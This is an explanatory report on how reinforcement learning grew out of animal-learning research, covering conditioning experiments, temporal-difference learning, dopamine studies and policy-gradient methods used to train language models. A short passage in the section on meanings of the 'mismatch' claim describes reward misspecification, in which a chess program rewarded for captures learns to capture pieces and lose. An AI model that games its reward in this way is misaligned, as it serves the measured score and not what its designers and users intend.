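# Reinforcement learning: methods drawn from animal learning, applied to large AI systems

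## Reinforcement learning and its origins in animal psychology

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and changes its behavior to get more reward. Nobody shows it the right action, so it has to find good actions by trying them. Programs that learned this way have beaten the best human players at Go, and AI companies now use the method to teach language models to write software and prove theorems.

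Much of the idea of reinforcement learning comes from psychologists who, from the 1890s on, studied how cats, dogs, rats and pigeons learn. Some critics therefore worry that learning rules taken from animals with simple behaviour are unsuited to large modern AI systems. This worry is called the mismatch claim in this report. People mean quite different things by it, and distinguishing them requires some vocabulary and history.

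### A rat in a maze

An experimenter puts a hungry rat into a small maze. The rat first reaches junction A, where the left arm is a dead end and the right arm leads to junction B. At B, the right arm is a dead end and the left arm holds food. If the rat makes a wrong turn, the trial ends and the experimenter lifts it out.

The rat is the agent, the thing that acts, and the maze is its environment. The rat's location is the state, and turning left or right is an action. Food counts as a reward of 1 and everything else as 0. The rat's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A new rat might turn left or right at random, while a practised one turns right at A and left at B. In an AI system, the policy is usually a neural network that takes a description of the situation and outputs a probability for each possible action.

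The return is the reward that the agent collects from a given moment to the end of the trial. A plain sum has an awkward property. In a maze that allowed wandering, a rat that dawdled for an hour before finding the food would earn exactly as much as one that ran straight to it. Researchers therefore often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

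Here R₁ is the reward for the next action, R₂ is the reward for the one after, and so on. If γ is 0.9, a rat at B that turns left gets a return of 1. A rat at A that makes both turns correctly gets a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from it, and it depends on the policy. For a rat that turns at random, B has a value of 0.5, since half its turns reach the food. A has a value of only 0.225, because the rat reaches B half the time and B is then worth 0.9 × 0.5. For the practised rat, the values are 1 at B and 0.9 at A. There is no food at A itself, so all its value comes from where it leads. The food arrives after the last turn, but the rat needed the first turn too. Working out which earlier actions contributed to a later reward is called credit assignment, and it is the main difficulty of the subject.

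A second difficulty is that the agent has to use what it has learned and also keep trying things that look worse. A rat that finds a crumb in one arm of a maze and goes back to it every time will never discover a larger pile elsewhere.

Engineers define the agent more narrowly than the rat's whole body. They treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including the rat's muscles and whatever computes the reward, even if that is inside the rat's own brain. The vocabulary has changed little. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as things that act, observe the effects, and use the feedback to adapt their policy.

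Reinforcement learning differs from most machine learning in the kind of feedback it uses. In supervised learning, the more common kind, each training example has a label with the correct answer, and the system corrects itself towards that label. The reward in reinforcement learning rates what the system did without supplying a correct answer. Richard Sutton, one of the field's two founders, told Communications of the ACM that this feedback is "evaluative", whereas a teacher's would be instructive. In *Reinforcement Learning*, his co-founder Andrew Barto (2019) compares it with film criticism, since a critic can pan a film without any idea of how to make a better one.

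### Classical and instrumental conditioning

Psychologists define associative learning as any learning that links a stimulus or an action with what follows it. They divide it into two types, and the distinction matters for reinforcement learning algorithms.

In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov sounded a metronome shortly before giving a dog food. At first the dog salivated only for the food, but after several repetitions it also salivated at the sound. The food came regardless of what the dog did. In instrumental conditioning, also called operant conditioning, the food depends on the animal's action. Harvard's *Pivotal role of reinforcement learning in modern large language models* gives the example of a rat in a box that gets a treat for pressing a lever after a light comes on. Over time, the rat learns to press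 the lever as soon as it sees the light.

Classical conditioning resembles learning values, and instrumental conditioning resembles improving a policy. The match is rough because it is hard to design an experiment in which the animal's behaviour makes no difference at all. For example, a rabbit that has learned that a tone precedes a puff of air closes its inner eyelid before the puff arrives, so its prediction has a useful effect. Sutton has described reinforcement learning as "basically instrumental learning", but many of its algorithms also contain a predictor that draws heavily on research into classical conditioning.

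### From puzzle boxes to learning machines

In the 1890s, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in crates that opened when the cat pulled a loop or stepped on a pedal. The cats first got out by accident, then got out faster with each round of trials. In 1911 he generalised this into the law of effect, the principle that an animal comes to repeat responses that are followed by satisfaction in a given situation and drops those followed by discomfort. Pavlov was working with dogs in the same years, and the word "reinforcement" seems to have entered the study of animal learning with the 1927 English translation of his book.

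B. F. Skinner extended conditioning from reflexes to behaviour in general. In *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs*, Crair (2025) describes how Skinner taught rats to handle marbles and pigeons to play tunes on a four-key piano by rewarding small steps towards each skill. Skinner thought this kind of learning was the building block of all behaviour, including human language.

Skinner also trained pigeons to guide a weapon. *Pigeons in a Pelican*, his 1960 account, dates the first tests to spring 1940 at the University of Minnesota. A pigeon in a jacket, able to move only its head and neck, steered a motorised hoist towards a bull's-eye to reach the grain at its centre. Officials turned the idea down more than once. General Mills, the flour company, then took it up as a public service, and in June 1943 the US Office of Scientific Research and Development gave the company a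 modest contract for what Skinner's team called Project Pigeon. By then the design had changed. A lens in the missile's nose threw an image of the target onto a translucent plate, the bird pecked at the image, and air valves around the plate turned the position of the pecks into steering corrections. The Pelican, the glider that the birds were to guide, had room for three of them, each with its own plate. The majority controlled the steering, and the team worked out a way to punish a bird that chose a different target until it switched to the majority's.

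Skinner's team rewarded the pigeons infrequently, a feature of training that also appears in modern systems. The team released a few grains at a time and made the rewards less and less frequent, until the birds would track a target for minutes without any grain. One bird tracked a street corner on an aerial photograph for five minutes. The government nevertheless refused to extend the contract in January 1944, and the armed forces never used the pigeons. Skinner blamed the difficulty of convincing physicists that anyone could control a pigeon's behaviour adequately. He may well have been right about the committee, but he was describing the rejection of his own project, and success on a laboratory simulator did not show that the pigeons would succeed in a falling missile.

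Computing pioneers adopted the same idea almost immediately. In 1948 Alan Turing outlined a "pleasure-pain system", a machine that tried actions at random, kept its tentative choices after a pleasure signal, and cancelled them after a pain signal. In 1951 Marvin Minsky, later a founder of AI research, built a learning machine from units he called Stochastic Neural-Analog Reinforcement Calculators, which he designed to imitate the adjustable connections between nerve cells. He also named the credit-assignment problem in a 1961 paper.

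The clearest of the early machines was built from matchboxes. Donald Michie, a British researcher, made it in the early 1960s to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), with one box for each position in the game. Each box held coloured beads, one colour for each legal move. To play, Michie drew a bead at random from the box for the current position and made the move of that colour, so anyone could count the beads in a box to see how likely the machine was to make each move. After the game he added beads to the boxes he had used if the machine had won, and removed beads if it had lost.

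Research on trial-and-error learning then nearly died out. Barto's explanation is that researchers mistook supervised learning, in which networks correct their errors against labelled answers, for trial and error. Others abandoned learning for symbolic AI, the attempt to write out the rules of thought by hand.

Harry Klopf, a scientist with the US Air Force, revived the idea of learning by trial and error. In 1972 he proposed that each neuron in the brain is a hedonist, adjusting its connections to get more of a local equivalent of pleasure and less of a local equivalent of pain. The Air Force funded a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to assess his proposal. Barto joined in 1977 as a postdoctoral researcher, and Sutton, whose first degree was in psychology, followed in 1978 and became his doctoral student. They concluded that AI had mostly neglected trial-and-error learning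 and that it was worth pursuing. Sutton told Crair that he had been "mining the psychological literature for animals" and thought of it as a secret weapon.

"We were kind of in the wilderness," Andrew Barto said of the early work on reinforcement learning (Daily Hampshire Gazette, 2025). In 1983 he, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson published a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, with no feedback except a penalty when it failed. One part of the program chose the pushes, and another learned to predict the penalty using an early form of what Sutton named temporal-difference learning. Barto and Sutton published their textbook in 1998. Faster computers and deep neural networks later brought successes that people outside the field noticed. AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the world's leading Go players in 2016 and 2017. Its successor AlphaGo Zero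 learned without any human games, from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery gave Barto and Sutton the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for developing the foundations of the field. ACM (2025) says that observations from psychology motivated their work in the early 1980s.

### The root that has no animals in it

Told like that, the story makes reinforcement learning sound like applied animal psychology. Half of its mathematics comes from somewhere else. In the 1950s engineers wanted to steer machines and industrial processes at the least cost, a problem they called optimal control, and the American mathematician Richard Bellman found a general way to solve it. His central equation states that the value of a state, under the best possible policy, equals the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the state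 where that action leads:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of state s, r(s, a) the reward for taking action a there, and s′ the next state. (Where chance plays a part, the equation averages over the possible next states.)

In the maze, one solves this by working backwards from the food. At B the best action gives a reward of 1, so V(B) = 1. At A the best action gives no immediate reward but leads to B, so V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. These are the values the rat reaches through practice, calculated without any runs through the maze. However, the calculation needs a complete map of the maze. It also becomes infeasible as the number of variables describing the state grows, a problem Bellman called the curse of dimensionality.

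Bellman also gave the field its standard description of a task, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. Optimal control usually assumes all of these are known. Reinforcement learning drops that assumption and has the agent learn by trial and error instead. The two traditions developed in parallel for about thirty years, until Chris Watkins, then a doctoral student, fully joined them in 1989 in an algorithm called Q-learning.

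Even some of the learning methods came from outside psychology. Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts (checkers) program learned to score positions by adjusting each score to better match the scores of later positions, much as temporal-difference learning does. Samuel did not mention animals, and he seems to have started from a suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about how a computer might play chess. Barto writes that he and his colleagues did not at first appreciate how close Sutton's method was to Samuel's.

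### What was simple about the animals

The mismatch claim is about animals with simple behaviour, but rats, pigeons and dogs do not have simple brains. A 1964 study found that pigeons could learn to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including ones in which the person was partly hidden. Programmers of that era could not write rules to do this.

The experimenters chose to study simple behaviour. They counted drops of saliva, presses of a lever and seconds to escape from a box. Skinner's birds wore jackets that left them little to do but peck. The choice of species also favoured simple behaviour. Crair reports that Skinner began his missile work with crows, found them intractable, and switched to pigeons, which he valued as practical birds that "can be made into a machine". The rule that psychologists inferred from such experiments was also simple, little more than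 "repeat what was rewarded". So when Crair writes that AI has supercharged the simple associative processes of the pigeon brain, the word "simple" fits the processes that the laboratory isolated. The apparatus was poorly suited to finding out how much else goes on in a pigeon.

### How a language model is made

A present-day language model begins with pretraining. A neural network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and training adjusts it towards the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, and there is no reward in the reinforcement-learning sense. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to complete tasks. Reinforcement learning follows, with the model as the policy, the text so far as the state, and the next token as the action. Over a longer timescale, an action can also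 be a command to an outside tool. For the original ChatGPT, people compared answers, a second network (the reward model) was trained to predict their preferences, and its score served as the reward. Since late 2024, when OpenAI announced its o-series of "reasoning" models and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1, developers have relied more and more on verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or the answer to a sum is correct.

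This second stage used to be a small final step, but it has grown quickly. Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind, Meta and Apple, says that more than half of its training work now involves reinforcement learning, up from "probably less than a quarter" six months before (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Much of that work is building practice environments, such as an imitation banking website where a model can try and fail. The growth is easier to believe than the exact figure, which comes from the company's head of product for these environments and covers only one supplier's business. Laboratories presumably need far less outside help to gather text for pretraining, so the share of their computing that goes to reinforcement learning could be a good deal lower.

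### What people mean by a mismatch

One version of the claim is that reward can get a lever pressed but cannot produce complex behaviour. In a famously hostile review of Skinner's book on language, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued this about children learning to speak. Many biologists hold a similar view about animals. Crair writes that Johan Lind, a biologist at Stockholm University, sees a paradox in biologists dismissing associative learning as too simple to explain clever animals while computer scientists celebrate it for producing humanlike behaviour in machines.

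Other people worry because they think reward strongly shapes behavior. A system that gets very good at earning reward will learn whatever the reward measures, which may not be what its designers intended. A chess program that scores points for capturing pieces can learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Barto mildly shares this worry. When Sutton dismissed fears about AI as overblown in their joint interview, Barto disagreed and told the Daily Hampshire Gazette's readers to be "cognizant of potential unexpected consequences", though he did not connect those consequences to animal learning.

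Another reply is that the method's origin in animal psychology does not matter, because the mathematics is general. A Markov decision process contains states, actions and rewards, and nothing in it specifies an animal. In its award announcement, ACM attributes the method's vast range of uses to the generality of that framework and to how little prior knowledge the algorithms require. ACM praises the psychology as inspiration and does not call it irrelevant, but anyone who wants to dismiss the mismatch claim outright will start from the same generality. Accepting that the mathematics is general does not settle the worry about what reward teaches, since a general method will maximise a badly chosen reward as readily as a good one.

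## Learning from errors in predicted reward

In the 1960s Leon Kamin, a psychologist at McMaster University in Canada, showed that an animal learns about a signal only if what follows is at least partly a surprise. Pavlov's dog salivated at the sound of a metronome that had been repeatedly paired with food, but the pairing alone doesn't explain why the dog learned to link them. Psychologists turned Kamin's finding into a formula, and an extension of that formula became a standard way for reinforcement learning systems to learn values.

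### Kamin's blocking experiment

In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1967) started with hungry rats that had learned to press a bar for food. While a rat was pressing, a noise or a light came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second electric shock. A rat that expects a shock presses less, so Kamin measured fear by dividing the number of presses during the signal by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the rat pressed as much during the signal as before it, and a ratio near 0 means it almost stopped pressing during the signal.

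Kamin gave groups of rats different training and then switched on the light alone:

| First stage | Second stage | Ratio for the light alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | Noise and light together, 8 shocks | 0.05 |
| Noise, 16 shocks | Noise and light together, 8 shocks | 0.45 |
| Noise, 24 shocks | None | 0.44 |
| Noise, 16 shocks | Noise and light together, 8 stronger shocks | 0.14 |

The first two groups saw the light followed by a shock equally often. The first group feared the light intensely, but the second hardly feared it at all, no more than the third group, which had never seen it before the test. In the second group, learning about the noise had blocked learning about the light.

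Kamin concluded that the rats saw the light but learned nothing about it because the noise already predicted the shock, and animals learn from a shock only when it surprises them. He had first guessed that the noise absorbed the rats' attention so fully that they never noticed the light. But of 153 rats trained on the noise, 106 pressed more when the light was first added than they had on the trial before, so they had noticed something new. The last row of the table supports his conclusion, because rats that expected the usual shock were surprised by one four times as strong, and they did learn to fear the light. Rats that got the strong shock from the start still showed blocking (0.36), so the change in strength mattered more than the strength itself.

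Later work on rabbits supports the same conclusion. After a tone had blocked rabbits from learning about a light, they learned about that light as fast as untrained rabbits. They would have been slower if the blocking had taught them to ignore the light.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put surprise into a formula. Each cue has a strength V, the amount of reward it predicts, and after every trial the strength of each cue that was present changes:

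change in V = learning rate × (reward − summed prediction)

The summed prediction adds up the strengths of all the cues present. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the animal got and what it expected. For Kamin's rats the "reward" was a shock, but the rule needs only a number for the size of the outcome. (The original has separate rate factors for the cue and the outcome, as Navarro sets out in *RW1972*, and the version here merges them.)

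Suppose a tone comes before food worth 1, and the learning rate is 0.3. The tone starts at 0.

- Trial 1: 0 + 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.30
- Trial 2: 0.30 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.51
- Trial 3: 0.51 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.51) = 0.657

The food is the same each time, but the animal learns less about the tone on each trial because the food surprises it less, and it stops learning once it predicts the food correctly.

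The same arithmetic produces blocking. After 16 trials with the noise alone, the noise has a strength of about 0.997. When the light is added, the summed prediction is 0.997 + 0, the error is 0.003, and the light gains about 0.001. For rats with no earlier training, both cues start at 0, so the first error is 1 and each cue gains 0.3. Both keep gaining strength until each is close to 0.5. If a stronger shock then counts as 2, the error for a rat trained on the noise rises from almost 0 to about 1, and the light gains 0.3 on that trial. These results depend on summing the predictions. If each cue had its own error, the light would gain 0.3 on its first trial whatever the rat had learned about the noise.

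Engineers had already found nearly the same formula without studying animals. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published a method for training simple artificial neurons that adjusts each input's weight in proportion to the error in the summed output. *Learning and Sequential Decision Making* (Barto, 1990) notes the parallel and adds that engineers use the method widely in signal processing and pattern recognition. The rule that best summarised conditioning in rats was also a general technique for correcting predictions, which is a reason to doubt that it is specific to rats.

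Blocking is less reliable than its fame suggests. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, by Maes, Boddez and colleagues, reports fifteen experiments on mice and rats, run over about a decade, that failed to produce a robust blocking effect. Most of them followed published procedures closely, and the last was an exact replication with a large sample. The team suspects that failures to find blocking have often gone unpublished. In a 2018 commentary, Fabian Soto replied that ten of the fifteen experiments used two cues for the same sense, such as two sounds, and that current theory expects weak blocking in that case. The team answered him in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*. Soto's point cannot explain the other five experiments, and it does not cast doubt on Kamin's own result, since Kamin used a noise and a light. Together, the findings suggest that blocking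 happens under conditions that nobody has fully identified. The case for learning from errors therefore needs more evidence than blocking, especially as some rival theories explain blocking without prediction errors.

### Adding time within a trial

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a trial as a single moment in which cues are present, an outcome arrives, and the cues' strengths change. It can't represent a light followed two seconds later by a tone, and two seconds after that by food. It also fails to predict one of Pavlov's findings. A dog that already salivated to a metronome learned to salivate to a black square shown just before the metronome, on trials without any food. The rule predicts that the square should gain no strength on those trials, because the reward is 0.

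Sutton's temporal-difference learning fixes this by comparing predictions made at successive moments. The return from any moment equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the moment after. So if the values are right, the value of the present state should equal the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Whatever gap remains is the error:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

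The agent then adds the learning rate times this error to V(now). The formula closely resembles Bellman's equation from the previous section, except that the agent needs no map. It corrects each state's value as it leaves that state. Surprisingly, it corrects one prediction using another, which may itself be wrong. This explains the black square, which gains value because it leads to the metronome, which already has value.

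In one example, states A, B and C always occur in that order, followed by a reward of 1. All values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and γ is 1.

| After trial | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

On the first trial, only C's value changes, since the agent leaves A and B for states that are still worth 0. On the second, the agent leaves B for C, which is now worth 0.5, so the error at B is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 and B's value rises to 0.25. On the third, A's value begins to rise for the same reason. Value moves backward from the reward, one state per trial, and with enough trials all three values approach 1. This is one way to solve credit assignment, since A gains value from a reward that arrives two steps later even though the agent compares only neighbouring states.

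The error also moves. At first it occurs when the reward arrives. Once the values have settled, the reward causes no error because C already predicts it. But if A appears without warning, the value rises from near 0 to 1, so the error now occurs at A. This shift later caught the attention of neuroscientists.

Moving value back one state per trial is slow when a task has hundreds of steps. Eligibility traces speed it up. Each state the agent visits gets a trace, a number that starts at 1 and shrinks at every step. When an error occurs, the agent corrects all recently visited states at once, each in proportion to its trace. In the example, if traces halve at each step, then C has a trace of 1 when the first reward arrives, B has 0.5 and A has 0.25. The error of 1 raises their values to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 respectively. After one trial, A has the value that it took three trials to reach without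 traces.

If traces vanish immediately, the method is the plain version above. If they never fade, each state learns from the reward that followed it, and the agent ignores its own later predictions. Traces that fade slowly carry credit back quickly, but they also credit whatever else happened along the way, including events that had no effect on the reward. The idea of eligibility came from Klopf, who proposed that a nerve cell's connections stay open to change for a short time after they are active.

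### TD-Gammon

Temporal-difference learning had its first striking success in backgammon. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, combined it with a neural network that estimated the chance of winning from a board position. His program, TD-Gammon, played more than a million games against itself, adjusting each estimate towards the next. It started with little knowledge of the game and came close to the level of the world's strongest players. Samuel's earlier draughts program had learned to beat him but never reached expert level.

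TD-Gammon needed a neural network because backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, far too many to list in a table with a value for each. Bellman's exact method would have to go through every position many times, and Barto and his colleagues estimated that a single pass would take the fastest computers of the day more than 1,000 years. TD-Gammon instead learned from positions that came up in play, and its network generalised to the rest. Barto says this changed his view of reinforcement learning, which had a deserved reputation for being slow. The comparison with Bellman's method is flattering, since nobody would have tried to solve backgammon by exhaustive passes. Learning from a single number is still slower than learning from labelled answers, but for problems of this size labelled answers may not exist.

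Barto's student Robert Crites then tried the approach on four lifts serving ten floors, a problem with more than 10²² states. After 60,000 hours of simulated operation, which took four days to run, his controller beat the best conventional methods the group knew of. It was not used in a real lift because Crites took an unrelated job right after his PhD.

Value networks like TD-Gammon's, usually called critics, also appear in some methods for training language models.

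### Dopamine neurons in monkeys

Sutton and Barto had developed temporal-difference learning as a computational method. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of dopamine-releasing cells in monkeys' brains. Dopamine is a chemical that affects learning and movement. Several theorists noticed that his results closely resembled the error in predicted reward that temporal-difference learning uses.

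*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), by Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague, compared the recordings with the theory. A monkey received drops of juice while an electrode recorded a single dopamine neuron. When the juice came unexpectedly, the neuron fired a burst. After the monkey had learned that a signal preceded the juice, the neuron fired at the signal and no longer reacted to the juice, so its firing did not simply track reward. If the signal came and the juice did not, firing fell below its normal level at about the time the juice was due. Nothing had happened to the monkey at that moment, so the drop had to reflect an expectation that juice would come then.

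The three results match the temporal-difference error in the example of A, B and C. An unexpected reward gives a positive error, a predicted reward gives none, and a missing reward gives a negative one, 0 − 1 = −1. Recordings alone could not show that the bursts cause learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether they do, using Kamin's design. They taught rats that one cue predicted sugar water, added a second cue, and used light to make dopamine neurons fire as the sugar water arrived, when the neurons would normally have stayed quiet. The rats learned about the second cue, which blocking would otherwise have prevented, so the artificial burst had the same effect on learning as a surprising reward.

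Barto wrote in 2019 that neuroscientists almost universally accept that dopamine bursts carry reward prediction errors. He was more cautious about whether these are temporal-difference errors in particular, saying the evidence supports the idea that they "might be". The main challenge since then has been to the temporal-difference theory.

### Does dopamine look backward?

In temporal-difference learning, the animal learns what usually follows a cue. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that dopamine instead supports learning backward from important events. In their model, when something important happens, such as a reward, the animal searches its memory for events that came before it more often than chance would explain. This takes much less work than looking forward from every cue, because rewards are much rarer than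 cues. The animal then converts what it has found into a forward prediction.

The two calculations usually give similar results, so the team designed eleven tests in mice for which the calculations should differ. In the first, mice with no laboratory experience got drops of sugar water at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine carries the usual error, the dopamine response to each drop should start high and fall a little as the mouse comes to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the response rose in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they were not just slow to discover that sugar is good.

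Several other tests went the same way:

- Dopamine responses to a cue appeared long before the mice began to lick in anticipation of the reward. The standard theory expects the two to develop together.
- When the delay between cue and reward grew from 3 seconds to 9, the mice adjusted their licking, but the dopamine response to the cue did not shrink.
- When the rewards stopped, the mice stopped licking at the cue while their dopamine neurons went on responding to it.
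- The team suppressed dopamine between the second of two cues and the reward. On the standard theory, this should have prevented learning altogether, and yet every mouse learned.

They also looked for a gradual shift of the burst from the reward back to the cue, like the shift of value in the example of A, B and C, but did not find one. Another group reported such a shift in mice the same year.

The dispute is mainly about what counts as a state. Temporal-difference learning needs a list of states, and nobody can see how a mouse divides up the time between rewards. Jeong and colleagues tested the usual assumptions and acknowledge that other assumptions might fit their data. But they object that a theory cannot be refuted if its states can be chosen after the fact. That is a fair objection to the theory as applied to animals, but it does not apply to the algorithm, because an engineer chooses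 the states in advance.

Lechen Qian, Mark Burrell and colleagues examined the question of states in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025). They trained mice to associate a cue with a reward, then gave extra rewards between trials. Licking and dopamine responses to the original cue declined when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when a second cue preceded them. The backward-looking model has trouble explaining this difference, because in both cases many rewards arrive without the original cue before them. Temporal-difference learning fits both results if the model includes states for the time between trials. Neural networks trained with this method developed similar states on their own, which partly answers the objection that theorists choose states to suit the data.

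Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, had favoured the causal account after a related experiment in rats. Huijeong Jeong and Vijay Namboodiri, first and senior authors on the 2022 paper, also co-wrote this one, so it is not independent support. On balance, the standard theory has survived, but it needs more careful assumptions about time than its textbook version makes.

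Dopamine also seems to do more than track reward. Kutlu (2022) found that it rises when mice encounter new stimuli that predict nothing, and fades as the mice get used to them. Raising or lowering that early response changed how well the mice later learned about the stimulus. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, presented a cue after the reward. Their animals learned to connect the two unless the experimenters silenced dopamine neurons during the transition from reward to cue. The team suggests that dopamine is a general teaching signal that marks any surprising event, not only reward, as worth learning from.

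These critics all still accept learning from errors. Jeong and colleagues point out that their own model includes errors in predicting how often events occur. So there is strong evidence that the mammalian brain does some kind of error-driven learning, but weaker evidence that it follows Sutton's exact equation. TD-Gammon's performance doesn't depend on whether that equation describes how mice learn.

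### Bees, flies and snails

Honeybees have about a million neurons, and activating just one of them can substitute for a reward in learning. A bee extends its tongue when sugar touches its antennae, and after an odour has preceded the sugar a few times, it extends its tongue at the odour too. In 1993 Martin Hammer gave bees the odour without the sugar and used an electrode to make one particular neuron fire instead. The bees later responded to the odour as if it had been paired with sugar. Hammer also reported that in trained bees this neuron came to fire at the odour, and fired less at sugar that followed the odour. The pattern resembles the one in Schultz's monkeys, although the bee's neuron releases octopamine, a relative of dopamine.

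Montague, Dayan and two colleagues built a model around this neuron in 1995. Their simulated bee flew over a field of blue and yellow flowers and learned from errors in predicted nectar. In an earlier experiment, real bumblebees had preferred flowers of a colour that always held a little nectar to flowers of another colour that held more but were often empty, even though the average was the same. The simulated bee showed the same preference. This result depended partly on an assumption that each extra drop of nectar is worth less than the one before, so it shows only that the learning rule could produce this behaviour in real bees.

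The evidence that fruit flies learn from errors in predicted reward is mixed. If experimenters activate one group of a fly's dopamine neurons while it smells an odour, the fly learns to avoid the odour, and if they activate another group, it learns to approach. So dopamine drives learning in flies, but it could do so by signalling reward and punishment themselves rather than errors in predicting them. Learning from prediction errors should produce blocking, in which an animal learns less about a new cue when another cue already predicts the outcome. Björn Brembs and Martin Heisenberg tested for blocking in 2001, with flies steering through a flight simulator, and found none.

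Maes and colleagues list published reports of blocking in humans, rodents, rabbits, honeybees, molluscs and snails. Their own experiments failed to produce blocking in animals where it was supposed to be routine, so the reports for bees and snails need caution too. In *The Ecosystem Path to General AI*, Strannegård, Engsner and colleagues (2021) write that reinforcement learning "is used across the animal kingdom". That claim goes well beyond the handful of species anyone has tested.

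The best evidence for learning from prediction errors comes from monkeys, rats and mice, and the evidence is patchier for animals with smaller brains. This fits poorly with the mismatch claim, which assumes that such learning rules belong to animals with simple behaviour. Monkeys can plan ahead, yet their dopamine neurons still respond when they receive more or less juice than predicted.

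## Strengthening rewarded actions, from puzzle boxes to language models

Predicting a reward is different from knowing how to get one. Pavlov's dog could expect food without doing anything, but the cats in Thorndike's puzzle boxes had to find an action that opened the door. AI companies now adjust language models using the policy gradient, a mathematical descendant of Thorndike's account of how the cats learned this.

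### The law of effect as a formula

Under the law of effect, satisfaction strengthens a response and discomfort weakens it, and stronger satisfaction or discomfort produces a bigger change. (Thorndike later gave up much of the part about discomfort, having decided that punishment does little to weaken a response.)

The law doesn't specify how big the change should be, or what counts as satisfying to an animal that is used to being fed. Policy-gradient methods specify both. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, lets the agent finish an attempt and then adjusts the policy for every action in it. In the form that Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, set out, the rule for each action is roughly:

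change in weights = learning rate × (return − baseline) × gradient of log π(a | s)

The weights are the neural network's adjustable numbers. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and the gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The return is the reward the agent received after the action, and the baseline is the reward it could have expected. An action becomes more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse, in proportion to the difference.

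The logarithm corrects for how often the agent tries each action. Suppose a policy picks one action 50% of the time and another 10%. The common action gets five times as many chances to be strengthened, so a rule that ignored this would favour whatever the agent already did. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, which makes each update for the rare action five times stronger and offsets the difference in frequency. Unlike Thorndike's account of how his cats learned, this rule guarantees that on average the weights move in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest.

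### Baselines and critics

The baseline matters. Suppose a rat turns left or right with equal probability, and gets 10 drops of juice on the left and 11 on the right. A number x sets its preference for the right. In the usual formula for two choices, with a learning rate of 1, a right turn at even odds raises x by half the return, and a left turn lowers it by half the return.

Without a baseline, a right turn shifts x by +5.5 and a left turn shifts it by −5. The average shift is +0.25, which is in the correct direction, but a rat that happens to turn left first will come to prefer the worse side strongly. With a baseline of 10.5, a right turn is 0.5 better than expected and shifts x by +0.25. A left turn is 0.5 worse than expected, so the rule weakens it, which also shifts x by +0.25. The average is the same as before, but the shift no longer depends on which way the rat happens to turn.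 Any baseline that doesn't depend on the action taken leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so a push that they all share cancels out.

The advantage is the return minus the baseline. It is a prediction error like the one in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but it changes an action as well as a prediction.

An actor-critic method learns its baseline. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second predictor that estimates the value of each state, often by temporal-difference learning. After each action, the critic's error, r + γV(next) − V(now), serves as the advantage of that action. The pole-balancing program that Barto, Sutton and Anderson published in 1983 worked this way.

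The two-junction maze shows what a critic adds. For a rat that turns at random, A has a value of 0.225 and B has a value of 0.5. When the rat turns right at A and reaches B, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.225 = +0.225, so the right turn gets stronger, even if the rat then takes the wrong arm at B and finds no food. After such a run without food, REINFORCE using the critic's values only as baselines would have weakened both turns, because the return from each was 0.

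### Restraints on the policy

The policy gradient gives the best direction only for the current policy. Generating attempts takes a lot of computation, so developers often use each batch for several updates, and after a few updates the policy differs from the one that generated the batch. Too large an update can ruin the policy, which then produces bad data for later updates.

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, discourages large steps. For each action, it divides the new probability by the old one and removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow band around 1, often 0.8 to 1.2. With that band, if a model gave a token a probability of 0.10 while writing a good answer, PPO pushes the probability up until it reaches 0.12. If the answer was bad, PPO pushes it down until it reaches 0.08. The probability can still move past these limits because updates for other tokens change the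 same weights. The next batch starts from the new values, so large changes are also possible over many rounds.

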